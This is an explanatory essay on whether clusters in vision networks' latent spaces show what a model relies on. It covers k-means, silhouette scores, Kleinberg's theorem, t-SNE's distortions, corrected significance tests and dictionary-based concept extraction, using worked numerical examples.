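# Clusters in the latent space of vision networks, and whether they show what a model uses

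## How images become points, and what is inferred from their groups

A vision network is a neural network that computes something from an image, such as the name of an object or a set of boxes around pedestrians. In the process, it turns the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred or several thousand, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a latent space of the network. The points for a collection of photographs are rarely spread evenly through this space. Photographs of dogs tend to lie near other photographs of dogs and night scenes near other night scenes, and sometimes the pictures from one camera lie apart from all the rest. A cluster is a group of points that are closer to one another than to the other points, with a gap or a thinly populated region around the group.

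Clusters are easy to find and look at. Since at least 2013, researchers have also treated them as evidence of what a network has learned and which properties of an image its output depends on. That interpretation combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and separating them takes some technical tools.

### From pixels to vectors

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A network passes these numbers through a series of layers. A basic layer computes

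h = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W and b are weights and offsets that training has fixed, and φ is a simple function applied to each number in turn. The commonest choice for φ, called ReLU, replaces every negative number by zero. The result h is the layer's activation vector for that image, and the next layer takes it as input. The course notes MIT's *Representation Learning* stress a distinction that newcomers often miss: the weights are the same for every image, while the activations change from image to image, and it is the activations that give an image its position.

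A layer can keep some information about an image and discard the rest. Suppose an image has two pixels, the left with brightness 0.9 and the right with 0.2, and a layer has two units, one computing left minus right and the other right minus left. The sums are 0.7 and −0.7, and ReLU sets the second to zero, so the activation vector is (0.7, 0). Adding 0.05 to both pixels leaves this vector unchanged. The vector shows which side is brighter and by how much, but no later layer can recover the overall light level from it.

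Each layer therefore moves the points. Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, describe a deep network as a series of geometric operations on the whole cloud of points, in which the weights stretch and squash the cloud and ReLU pushes many points onto the axes. So a network has as many latent spaces as layers, and a statement about its clusters is incomplete unless it specifies the layer. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) plotted the same images at successive layers of image classifiers and found that their arrangement became more orderly with depth, while differences among images of the same class could fade or vanish.

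In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write a network as ŷ = g(f(x)). The encoder f turns the image x into a representation z = f(x), and the head g turns z into the prediction ŷ. Most clustering work takes z from late in the network, often from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Some networks need an extra step to get one vector per image. A vision transformer, for example, cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus a vector called the class token that represents the whole image.

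Researchers commonly measure how close two vectors a and b are by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, √Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ)². Cosine similarity is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The two measures can rank neighbours differently. If a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3), then c is closer to a by Euclidean distance (1.41 against 5), but b is closer by cosine similarity (1 against 0.96). The choice matters for attributes such as lighting. In the two-pixel layer above, halving the brightness of both pixels halves the vector's length without changing its direction, so a dimmed copy is some Euclidean distance from the original but has a cosine similarity of 1 with it. Many researchers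 rescale every vector to length 1 before they cluster. Squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order.

### Where the weights come from

Training sets the weights, which determine where the points end up. The classic method uses class labels. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network of 60 million parameters to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. Matching augmented views needs no labels. The training program makes two altered copies of each image, such as two crops with shifted colours, and adjusts the weights so that their vectors come out close together, usually while pushing the vectors of different images apart. Image-text matching does the same with a photograph and its caption. The best-known result is CLIP, a model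 that places pictures and sentences in a shared space. In denoising, the program adds random noise to an image and trains the network to remove it. Diffusion models learn to generate pictures this way.

How informative a cluster is depends partly on these objectives. A classifier succeeds exactly when it places the images of each class in their own region of the output space, so tight class clusters near its output only confirm that it is accurate. Clusters that nobody trained for, such as a split by camera in a network trained to name objects, are more informative.

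### Grouping the points and naming the groups

Researchers usually run a trained encoder over a collection of images, keep one vector for each image, and group the vectors with a clustering algorithm. They then look at a few images from each group and give the group a name.

The most popular algorithm is k-means, in which the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For example, suppose k = 2 and there are six points in the plane: A (1, 1), B (2, 3), C (3, 2), D (7, 7), E (8, 9) and F (9, 8). The centres start at A and B, which is a poor choice because both are in the same corner.

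| Round | Centres | Nearest to centre 1 | Nearest to centre 2 | New centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) and (2, 3) | A | B, C, D, E, F | (1, 1) and (5.8, 5.8) |
| 2 | (1, 1) and (5.8, 5.8) | A, B, C | D, E, F | (2, 2) and (8, 8) |
| 3 | (2, 2) and (8, 8) | A, B, C | D, E, F | no change |

In the first round, C goes to the second centre because its squared distance to B is 2 and to A is 5. The second centre then moves towards the upper right, to the mean of its five points, so B and C switch to the first centre. No point switches in the third round. The poor start did no harm in this example, but it can with thousands of points in hundreds of dimensions, where different starts often lead to different groupings.

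Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Ward's version measures closeness by how much a merger would increase the total squared distance from points to the centre of their group. On the six points, B joins C and E joins F, each adding 1 to the total. A and D then join their neighbours, adding 3 each, and merging the two remaining groups adds 108. A jump that large suggests that two is the right number of groups. The method also returns the same answer every time, which was one reason Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, preferred it to k-means. They also found that vectors rescaled to length 1 gave better clusters than raw ones.

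Both algorithms always return a grouping, whether or not it suits the data. For example, if we run k-means on the same six points to find three groups, starting from A, D and E, it separates D from E and F.

Many researchers plot the points as well as, or instead of, clustering them. t-SNE places high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours close, and its plots tend to show separate groups. These groups can be misleading. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) shows a plot with two clear clusters made from points that were almost equally far from one another. Some work runs the clustering on the plot itself. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reduced vectors of 4,096 numbers to 50, used t-SNE to reduce them to two dimensions, and then applied k-means. *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model* (2025) likewise ran k-means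 on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of CLIP vectors and sorted 1,000 test images into 43 groups. Groups found this way may not exist in the full space.

Naming the groups is the least mechanical step. *MixAtlas* (Wen, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) sorted the training images of a model that handles pictures and text together. It rescaled the images' CLIP vectors and ran k-means with k = 10, then had annotators name each group after the dominant content of a small random sample. Some names are predictable, such as natural landscapes or informational graphics, but two are stock-photo agencies, Alamy and Shutterstock, and one is "miscellaneous". A visible watermark would be enough to produce the agency groups. Whatever the cause, their names refer to the pictures' source, while most of the other names describe content.

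Software can also name the clusters, but this still involves human judgement. *Viral Images* (2026) averaged the CLIP vectors in each cluster of historical newspaper photographs and looked for the closest match among candidate labels such as "portrait", "building" and "marketing advertisement", which the researchers had written after browsing the clusters. They first set the threshold for a confident match at 0.2485, then lowered it to 0.24 because many clusters of advertisements remained ambiguous.

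### Three premises

Some papers move from naming a group to making a claim about the model. *DeCAF* (2013), an early study of reusable network features, reported "very good clustering of semantic classes" in t-SNE plots and took this to suggest that the features were good for recognising objects in general. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) plotted a small network's activations for handwritten 4s and 9s, found two separate islands, and concluded that the network had learned "a powerful internal representation for classification". That may well be true, but any network that tells 4s from 9s must separate them somewhere, and the islands don't show which strokes it uses to do so. *SCALEX* (2025) goes further and treats clusters inside a diffusion model as showing which concepts matter more to the model than others.

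Spelled out, the claim that a cluster reveals what a model relies on needs three premises:

1. The groups exist in the full latent space, and are no artefact of the drawing or of the number of groups requested.
2. The groups match the attribute that gave them their names, rather than something that merely tends to accompany it.
3. The model uses that attribute: a change to it inside the network, with all else held fixed, changes the output.

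An invented case shows that these are independent. A network scores street photographs for whether they contain a pedestrian. An engineer clusters the network's representations of 2,000 photographs and gets two groups. She looks at ten photographs from each group and finds that those from one were taken by day and those from the other at night. She concludes that the network relies on daylight.

Suppose first that the photographs cover the whole twenty-four hours. In the full space they form one long, evenly filled band from noon through dusk to midnight, and k-means, set to two groups, cuts it at dusk. The two halves match day and night as well as any labelling could, and the network uses the light, since darkening a representation lowers the pedestrian score. Only the first premise is false, because the points do not form two separate groups. The mistake still matters if it leads the engineer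 to test at noon and at midnight but never at dusk.

The gap between the groups could also be real but come from the cameras' processing, if one camera took most of the day pictures and another took most of the night ones. A few daytime pictures from the second camera would then lie in the "night" group, and seeing them would reveal that the groups reflect the camera. If they make up 3 per cent of that group, a random sample of ten misses them about 74 times in 100. Darkness may still lower the pedestrian score through small differences inside each group, in which case the engineer's conclusion is true even though her clusters are not evidence for it.

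Two coordinates are enough to test the third premise. Suppose the first is 10 by day and 0 by night, and the second is 1 if there is a pedestrian and 0 if not. Every photograph then falls on one of four points: (10, 1), (10, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0). Any clustering method asked for two groups will separate day from night, ten units apart, and the clusters will match that attribute perfectly. Now suppose the head computes the score as 0 × first + 1 × second. Daylight then has no effect on the output. The score depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, which appears as a gap of one unit inside each cluster, and the engineer would probably not notice that gap.

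Clustering bears directly on only the first two premises. Wan and colleagues sort methods of explanation by whether they record associations, intervene on the model, or simulate alternative inputs. Under that scheme a cluster is an association, because finding it doesn't involve changing the model or its inputs. An attribute can be readable from the representation even if the model doesn't use it.

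### What people do with the groups

How many of the premises someone needs depends on what they use the clusters for. The least demanding use is finding out what a large collection contains. Nguyen and Kornblith point out that a person looking at one picture per second would need more than a lifetime to get through JFT-4B, a training set of some four billion images, whereas a few pictures from each cluster give a working idea of it. *JPEG AIC2026* (2026) used clusters to choose varied test pictures for research on image compression. It computed a 1,024-number class token for each candidate with DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, and ran k-means with 60 groups. This use doesn't require even the first premise, because one picture from each group still gives a varied set if the cloud has no gaps and k-means merely cuts it into 60 pieces.

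Looking for shortcuts requires more evidence. A shortcut is an attribute that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Nguyen and Kornblith recount the best-known case, in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on a network's representations of chest X-rays. Among the images labelled pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), they found a large cluster with chest drains. Doctors insert drains to treat the condition, so a model that detects them can score well but be useless for diagnosis. The cluster shows that the shortcut was available in the data. The third premise, that a given classifier uses it, needs a separate test, for instance on untreated patients.

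The most ambitious use of clusters is to judge whether a model is good enough to trust. *VERSE* (2026), which studies models that read scanned documents, plots 152 validation images and treats well-separated clusters as a sign of a capable model and tangled ones as a sign of poor performance. Such judgments need other evidence, because the clusters in the four-spot example would look just as clean if the head gave the pedestrian coordinate a weight of zero too, and so gave every photograph the same score. Clusters may also be specific to one training run. When Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same architecture several times from different random starts, the clusterings matched the true categories about equally well each time, but for most layers they grouped substantially different images together.

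## What makes a set of points a cluster

In one version of the pedestrian example, k-means split an even band of photographs in two at dusk, and the engineer could not have told from the output that the two groups were one band. To distinguish a band from two clusters, she needs a definition of a cluster and a way to measure how well her points fit it.

### Separation and density

One common definition rests on separation: the points of a cluster lie closer to one another than to the points of any other cluster. The silhouette score measures this. For a point i, let a(i) be its mean distance to the other points of its own cluster, and b(i) its mean distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Then

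s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the score of a whole clustering is the average of s(i) over all points. It ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that the clusters are far apart for their size, a value near 0 that there is hardly any separation, and a negative value that many points lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

A high silhouette score does not require a gap between clusters. For example, k-means with two clusters splits six points at positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 between 3 and 4. For the point at 1, the mean distance to the other points in its cluster is a = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and the mean distance to the points in the other cluster is b = (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4, so its silhouette is (4 − 1.5)/4, or about 0.63. The points at 2 and 3 get 0.67 and 0.25, the other half mirrors these values, and the average is 0.51. On a line filled evenly with a very large number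 of points, the average rises to 0.63. The engineer's band would therefore get a respectable score even though it has no gap where k-means splits it.

The opposite error occurs in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose two round, bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds in 100 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 6 apart. Only about one point in 740 falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the centres, so the clouds are two distinct populations. But random differences in all 100 dimensions add to the distance between any two points, so two points from the same cloud are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 apart, and two from different clouds √236 ≈ 15.4 apart. Because these distances are so similar, the silhouette is only about 0.08. A real division in a latent space of several hundred dimensions can therefore score far lower than an imaginary one on a line.

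The other common definition is based on density, and treats a cluster as a crowded region of any shape surrounded by a sparser one. A typical density-based algorithm counts each point's neighbours within a chosen radius, links points with many neighbours if they lie within that radius of one another, and leaves isolated points out of every group. Unlike k-means, it can return a single group, and it will do so on an evenly spread cloud of points if the radius is suitable. A suitable radius is hard to find in 100 dimensions, where most distances between points are nearly the same.

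The two definitions can disagree about the same points. For example, 20 photographs might show two cars, each from ten successive angles. Their points might form two parallel rows, one for each car, with neighboring points 1 apart within each row and the rows 3 apart. Splitting the points by row separates the cars, while cutting across the middle of both rows separates the first five angles from the last five.

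| | Split into rows (by car) | Cut across the rows (by angle) |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared distance to the centres (lower is better) | 165 | 85 |
| Average silhouette (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Weakest link (lower is better) | 0.33 | 3 |

The cut by angle scores better on the first measure, which is the total that k-means tries to reduce. It also scores better on the silhouette, because both measures reward compact, roundish groups. The weakest link measure comes from Ackerman and Ben-David's *Measures of Clustering Quality*. It is the longest step needed to connect members of the same cluster through chains of nearby points, divided by the shortest distance between clusters. Each row is a chain with steps of 1, and the rows are 3 apart, which gives 0.33. By this measure, the only sensible division is by car. An analyst who used k-means and confirmed the result with a silhouette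 score would have seen the two measures agree and missed the gap between the rows, which is the only gap in the data.

### Kleinberg's theorem

One might hope for an algorithm that avoids these disagreements and always finds the right groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no algorithm can satisfy three conditions that all sound harmless. He treated a clustering algorithm as a function that takes the distances between the points and returns a grouping, and asked for the following:

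1. Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged.
2. Richness: for every possible grouping of the points, some set of distances makes the algorithm return it.
3. Consistency: if we shrink distances inside the returned groups and stretch distances between them, the algorithm returns the same groups again.

Richness requires that some set of distances, D, makes the algorithm put all the points in one group, and that another set, E, makes it put each point in its own group. If we scale E down until its largest distance is below the smallest distance in D, scale invariance requires the algorithm to still put each point in its own group. But we can also get the scaled-down E from D by reducing distances inside D's single group, so consistency requires the algorithm to return a single group, which is a contradiction. A slightly longer argument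 shows the same conflict between any grouping and a finer version of it, so excluding these two extreme groupings doesn't help.

The theorem concerns algorithms that must return a grouping for every possible set of distances. It leaves open whether a particular set of image vectors has a gap in it, so it doesn't show that clusters are always a matter of the observer's judgment. An algorithm can meet any two of the conditions, and those in common use fail at least one. For instance, k-means with a fixed k fails richness because it always returns k groups.

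Most of the later debate has been about consistency. Six years after Kleinberg's paper, Ackerman and Ben-David argued that this condition is too strict. Their example starts with six good clusters and uses only permitted changes to move them into three tight bunches. The six clusters are no worse than before, but three now describe the data better, and a consistent algorithm that returned six at the start must still return six. They therefore restated the conditions for quality measures, which score a given grouping, and required only that permitted changes never lower the score. These conditions are compatible, and several natural measures meet all of them, even though no clustering function can meet all of Kleinberg's.

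Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, kept the focus on algorithms but required the same grouping only when the natural number of clusters has not changed. They found that number with a version of the elbow method. Let OPTₖ be the lowest possible cost of a grouping into k groups. Their rule picks the k with the largest ratio OPTₖ₋₁/OPTₖ, where adding the last group cuts the cost by the largest factor. For the six points A to F of the earlier k-means example, the cost (the total squared distance to the centres) falls from 116 with one group to 8 with two and 5 with three. The ratio is 14.5 at k = 2 and 1.6 at k = 3, so the rule picks two groups.

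With this change, single linkage, an algorithm that joins groups through their closest points, meets all the conditions. k-means meets them only on data with very clear clusters of similar size, where every point is more than 5.3 times as far from any other cluster's centre as from its own. Point D in the six-point example looks well placed, but its factor is only 5. In the two clouds in 100 dimensions, the typical factor is 11.7/10, or about 1.2. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) reached a similar result for Kleinberg's original conditions, also by assuming gaps that it describes as very large. These guarantees are therefore of little use for clustering real image vectors.

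The elbow method can help to choose between two groups and five, but it cannot show that there are any groups at all, because it excludes k = 1 from the start as a trivial answer. On an evenly filled line, the ratio is about 4 at k = 2 and smaller for every larger k, so the rule gives two clusters where there are none.

### How t-SNE makes a plot

Many researchers decide whether a set of points is a cluster by looking at a t-SNE plot. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. What the plot can show depends on how the method turns distances between points into positions.

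The program first converts distances into affinities, which express how strongly each point counts another as its neighbour. For a point i, the affinity to j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the points and the sum runs over all points k except i. The affinities of each point add up to 1. They fall off quickly with distance, at a rate set by σᵢ, the width of the neighbourhood around point i.

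The user controls these widths by setting the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have. For each point, the program finds the σᵢ that makes the entropy of the affinities equal to the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. Entropy measures how widely the affinities are spread. Suppose a point has three others at squared distances 1, 9 and 9, and 2σᵢ² = 4. Its affinities are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the perplexity is 1.95, or about two effective neighbours. Because each point gets its own width, a sparse region and a crowded one can look equally dense in the plot. The program then averages the two affinities for each pair and divides by the number of points n, so pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

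Next it places the points in the plane, usually at random, and computes affinities between these positions y by a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different points. This function falls off more slowly than the first one, so moderately distant points can spread out in the plane instead of crowding together. The program then moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

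KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, so the program tends to keep near neighbours together. Placing two unrelated points close together adds much less. In the first few hundred steps, most programs also multiply every pᵢⱼ by a constant such as 12. This multiplication, called early exaggeration, pulls neighbours into tight bunches that can still move past one another. The search stops at an arrangement that no small move improves, which may not be the best one overall.

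### The same plot from different data

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, by Noah Bergam, Szymon Snoeck and Nakul Verma, proves that the strength of clusters in a data set can't be inferred with certainty from their strength in a t-SNE plot. For any dataset, any division of it into clusters of at least two points, and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset that has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but whose silhouette score is the original score times that factor. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

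Adding the same constant to every squared distance between points does not change the affinities that t-SNE uses to make a plot. Suppose every distance is 1 within two groups and 3 between them, which gives a silhouette of (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108. The distances become 10 and about 10.39, and the silhouette drops to 0.39/10.39, or about 0.04. In the formula for p(j|i), the change multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−99/(2σᵢ²)), which cancels. The same perplexity therefore gives the same σᵢ, and t-SNE can produce the same plot.

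One way to increase all the squared distances between points by the same amount is to give each point a new coordinate of its own, equal to √49.5 ≈ 7.04 for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two new coordinates, which adds 49.5 + 49.5 = 99 to their squared distance. Real data comes close to this when each image has many details that it shares with no other. Random noise spread over many dimensions adds almost the same amount to every squared distance.

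This complicates the idea that t-SNE exaggerates. The two clouds in 100 dimensions had a silhouette of only 0.08, but they were two populations, so a plot that shows two islands is correct. Bergam and colleagues plotted a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances became more alike but the plots hardly changed, and they grant that ignoring a constant may be a useful way to filter out noise. The impostor also keeps the order of each image's neighbours and shrinks only the differences between their distances. An analyst therefore can't read the width of a gap from the plot, but the neighbour order on which the islands depend may well be sound.

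A second theorem shows a more serious problem with t-SNE. For any two plots it can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets, one for each plot, whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In a demonstration with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changing the squared distances by at most about 1 per cent produced very different plots. The changes were deliberate, and random ones would rarely produce a plot chosen in advance. But high-dimensional vectors are often nearly equally far apart, and small differences in the data can then determine what the plot looks like.

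A single extra point can also hide real clusters. In a test with 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, adding one point at the overall mean destroyed the two islands. In so many dimensions, nearly every point is closer to the mean than to its neighbours, so the added point received most of the affinity. No t-SNE plot can show how extreme outliers are, either. In a test with 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other records. Principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions of greatest spread, kept most of the frauds apart. A rare kind of image might therefore be absorbed into an ordinary island in a t-SNE plot.

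Using similar tools doesn't solve the problem. UMAP, the main alternative to t-SNE, produced much the same plot for a set of blood-cell data and for its impostor, although the groups of points were in different positions. It was also just as unstable when the distances between points were nearly equal. Many analysts first reduce their vectors with principal component analysis. This makes the invariance inexact, but datasets with very different cluster strength still produced similar plots.

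### When a plot can be trusted

t-SNE also has theoretical support. In *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that, under three assumptions, each cluster contracts exponentially fast to a small ball during the early exaggeration phase. The main assumption is that every pair of points in the same cluster has at least a tenth of the affinity it would have if each point's affinity were spread equally over the cluster's members. The other two are that the step size and the exaggeration factor suit the data and that the points start in a small square. The less affinity a cluster has with the other points, the smaller its ball. Two clusters could contract to the same place, but this is extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) extended the guarantee to a broad class of well-separated clouds of points.

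According to these results, well-separated clusters in the data will appear in the plot. Linderman and Steinerberger also conclude that the number of separate groups in the plot is a lower bound on the number in the data. This is compatible with the theorem about impostors because the two use different definitions of a cluster. Linderman and Steinerberger define a cluster by its affinities, and an impostor has the same affinities as the original, so both count as equally clustered under their theorem. Bergam and colleagues measure clusters by distances, as the silhouette does. A reader who cares about distances in the latent space, for instance because another program will use them to compare images, can't rely on the lower bound.

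The guarantees also don't cover all the data that people plot. In 2021, Yang and colleagues presented real datasets that did not meet the separation conditions of the 2018 theorem, and t-SNE failed to show their known clusters even after reasonable tuning. t-SNE can also distort continuous shapes. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran a standard t-SNE program on a plain line in three dimensions, the random start left the line tangled, and the later steps could not untangle it. A stronger exaggeration factor with a smaller step size recovered the line. The engineer's band from noon to midnight is this kind of line, so a default plot could easily misrepresent it.

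The same analysis shows that early exaggeration behaves much like spectral clustering, a method that groups points by how strongly chains of neighbours connect them. Researchers often check the islands in a t-SNE plot by running spectral clustering and colouring the plot by the result. Linderman and Steinerberger warn against counting a match between colours and islands as independent support, because the researcher has in effect run nearly the same procedure twice.

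### Checks in the full space

Better evidence comes from the original vectors. The most direct check is to compare their clustering score with the scores of artificial datasets that have no groups. The analyst generates many such datasets, each with the same number of points and a similar overall spread, then runs the same algorithm and computes the same score on each. If 20 out of 999 artificial datasets score at least as well as the real one, data without clusters would produce a score this good about 2 per cent of the time.

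This comparison explains both of the puzzling silhouette scores. The engineer's band scores 0.63, but so does any evenly filled line, so the score is not evidence of clusters. The two clouds in 100 dimensions score only 0.08, but that is well above the score of about 0.006 for a single large cloud of that kind cut in half. The choice of reference matters, though. An evenly filled band has no gap, but a test against a Gaussian reference may still detect a difference because the band differs from a Gaussian cloud in many other ways. A fair reference shares every feature of the data except the one being tested, which is hard to arrange for a curved cloud in hundreds of dimensions.

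Another check is to cluster many random subsets of the images and record how often two images land in the same cluster when both are drawn. Groups that change with every draw are probably products of the algorithm. This happens with an evenly filled disc, because k-means can cut it in any direction. But stable groups are not necessarily separate. K-means splits a long, evenly filled band the same way each time, because cutting it across the middle minimizes the error. Resampling the images also leaves the network unchanged, and we have already seen that a new training run can group different images together.

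Changing the distance measure and the number of groups, k, also helps. If the clusters vanish under cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, they may have reflected how strongly the images activated the layer more than which pattern they produced. Raising k shows whether a group has an edge. As k goes from three to five, a well-separated cluster tends to split internally while its outer border stays in place, whereas in an even cloud all the borders move.

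If the images have labels, one can also check whether each image's nearest neighbours belong to its class. Kotyan, Chen and Vargas (2024), in *Linking Robustness and Generalization*, ranked the other images by their distance from each image, found the rank of the first one from a different class, and divided that rank by the size of the class. They called a class clustered if most of its images had many others of the same class nearby before the first from a different class, fractured if most had almost none, and overlapped if it fell in between. In networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their input, an average of 760 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes were fractured, 158 were overlapped and 82 were clustered. The researchers found t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors subjective and could not use them to compare networks reliably.

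Those figures are a useful corrective to tidy plots, but the measure can't establish that a class is "fractured". A class gets a low rank if it consists of several separate groups, but also if it forms a single group that overlaps with a similar class, such as another breed of dog. The count ends at the first neighbour from another class, so a single mislabelled image can lower the rank of all the images around it.

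### Testing groups on the data that defined them

The most common mistake is to test clusters on the same data used to form them. An analyst clusters the vectors, computes the mean of each cluster, and runs a standard test for a difference between the means. The test nearly always finds one, because clustering puts vectors that differ into different groups. For example, if an analyst draws 1,000 numbers from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and splits them at 0, the two halves have means of about 0.8 and −0.8. The standard test statistic is about 42, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant.

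Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed that clusters can appear to differ significantly even when the data contain no groups. They drew 100 points from one Gaussian cloud in two dimensions, used an agglomerative algorithm to split them into three clusters, and tested whether the means of two randomly chosen clusters differed. Over 2,000 such datasets, the p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if there is no true difference) were far too small. They found the same flaw in a routine of Seurat, a popular program for analysing single-cell data.

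Finding the clusters in one half of the data and testing them on the other half does not solve the problem either. To run the test, the analyst assigns the new points to clusters by their position. All the points on the left go to the left cluster, so the means again differ by construction.

Gao and colleagues instead corrected the p-value for how the groups were formed. They calculated how often the means would be at least as far apart as observed, counting only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. To do this, they moved the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their means, left everything else in place, and found the distances at which the algorithm still returned the same clusters. In one of their examples, the means were 4 apart and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8, so the test compared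 4 only with distances in that range.

The correction can turn apparently strong evidence into almost none. Suppose two clusters of ten points each lie in the plane, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and means 2 apart. The standard p-value is exp(−2²/0.4), or about 0.00005. If the algorithm would have returned these clusters only if their means were at least 1.9 apart, the corrected value is exp(−(2² − 1.9²)/0.4), or about 0.38.

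Other researchers have since adapted the test. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) covers k-means, *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) tests one coordinate at a time, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) handles more than two clusters together. The single-coordinate version is useful for finding which units of a layer distinguish two clusters of images.

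Even the corrected test has limits for image vectors. In its basic form, it assumes Gaussian noise that has the same known size in every coordinate and is uncorrelated between coordinates, and network activations rarely meet these assumptions. It also tests for a difference in means, which two groups can have without a gap between them. In the engineer's band, the photographs run from day through dusk to night without a break, but the day half and the night half have different means, so a correct test should find a difference.

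She could look for the gap itself by clustering half of the photographs, drawing a line through the two centres, and projecting the other half onto it. This avoids the flaw in the split-sample test of means, because she fixes the line before looking at the second half and doesn't sort those photographs into groups. Two humps with few photographs between them would support two clusters, and a level distribution would point to a band.

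## Clusters, directions and curves as ways to store an attribute

Even if the engineer's photographs form a single band, the network may still encode the light level, because a photograph's position along the band can record it more finely than two groups could. A cluster is only one way a layer can store an attribute, and the literature describes at least two others.

### Three forms

In the clustered form, each value of the attribute has its own region, with few points in between. With a direction, each unit increase in the attribute adds the same vector to the representation, whatever else the image shows. If darkness adds v and rain adds w, the representation of a dark, rainy street is that of the plain street plus v + w, so a single representation can store many attributes at once.

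The third way to store an attribute is as a curve or a surface. Suppose a camera takes 36 photographs of a car as it makes one full turn on a turntable. The last photograph resembles the first, so the natural layout for them in latent space is a ring. A ring has no gaps to separate clusters and no straight line along which the angle keeps increasing. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites such circles for days of the week and months, and viewing direction is an obvious candidate in vision.

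A linear probe, a small predictor that draws a flat boundary through the latent space to read off an attribute, can succeed even when the attribute has no consistent direction. Researchers often infer a direction from a probe's success, but that inference can fail. Suppose a layer places a car at (0, 0) by day and (3, 0) by night, and a pedestrian at (0, 3) by day and (1, 5) by night. A boundary at 0.5 on the first axis separates day from night perfectly, yet nightfall moves the car by (3, 0) and the pedestrian by (1, 2), which are different directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting that linear separation holds for many modern models but treating as open whether their concepts have consistent directions and whether any linear structure carries over between sets of images that look very different.

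### One formula for the methods

Most methods for finding attributes without labels fit the same equation,

X ≈ ZD

where X has one row for each image, holding its representation. The rows of D, called atoms, are vectors in the latent space, and together they make up a dictionary. Each row of Z is a recipe that gives the amount of each atom to add to rebuild one image. The program looks for the Z and D that make the total squared error ‖X − ZD‖² as small as possible. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) recast the existing methods in this way, and *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that they differ only in their constraints.

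| Method | Constraint | Data it suits | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | One entry of 1 in each row of Z, the rest 0 | Each image belongs to one compact group | Attributes that combine freely |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Atoms at right angles to one another | A few directions with a large spread | Weak attributes, and directions that are not at right angles |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative entries in Z or D | Parts that add up and never cancel | Attributes with two opposite poles |
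| Archetypal analysis | Entries in each row of Z are non-negative and sum to 1; atoms are mixtures of real points | Images that lie between a few extremes | Anything outside those extremes |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Only a few non-zero entries in each row of Z | Many attributes, few of them present at once | Attributes present everywhere, and curves |

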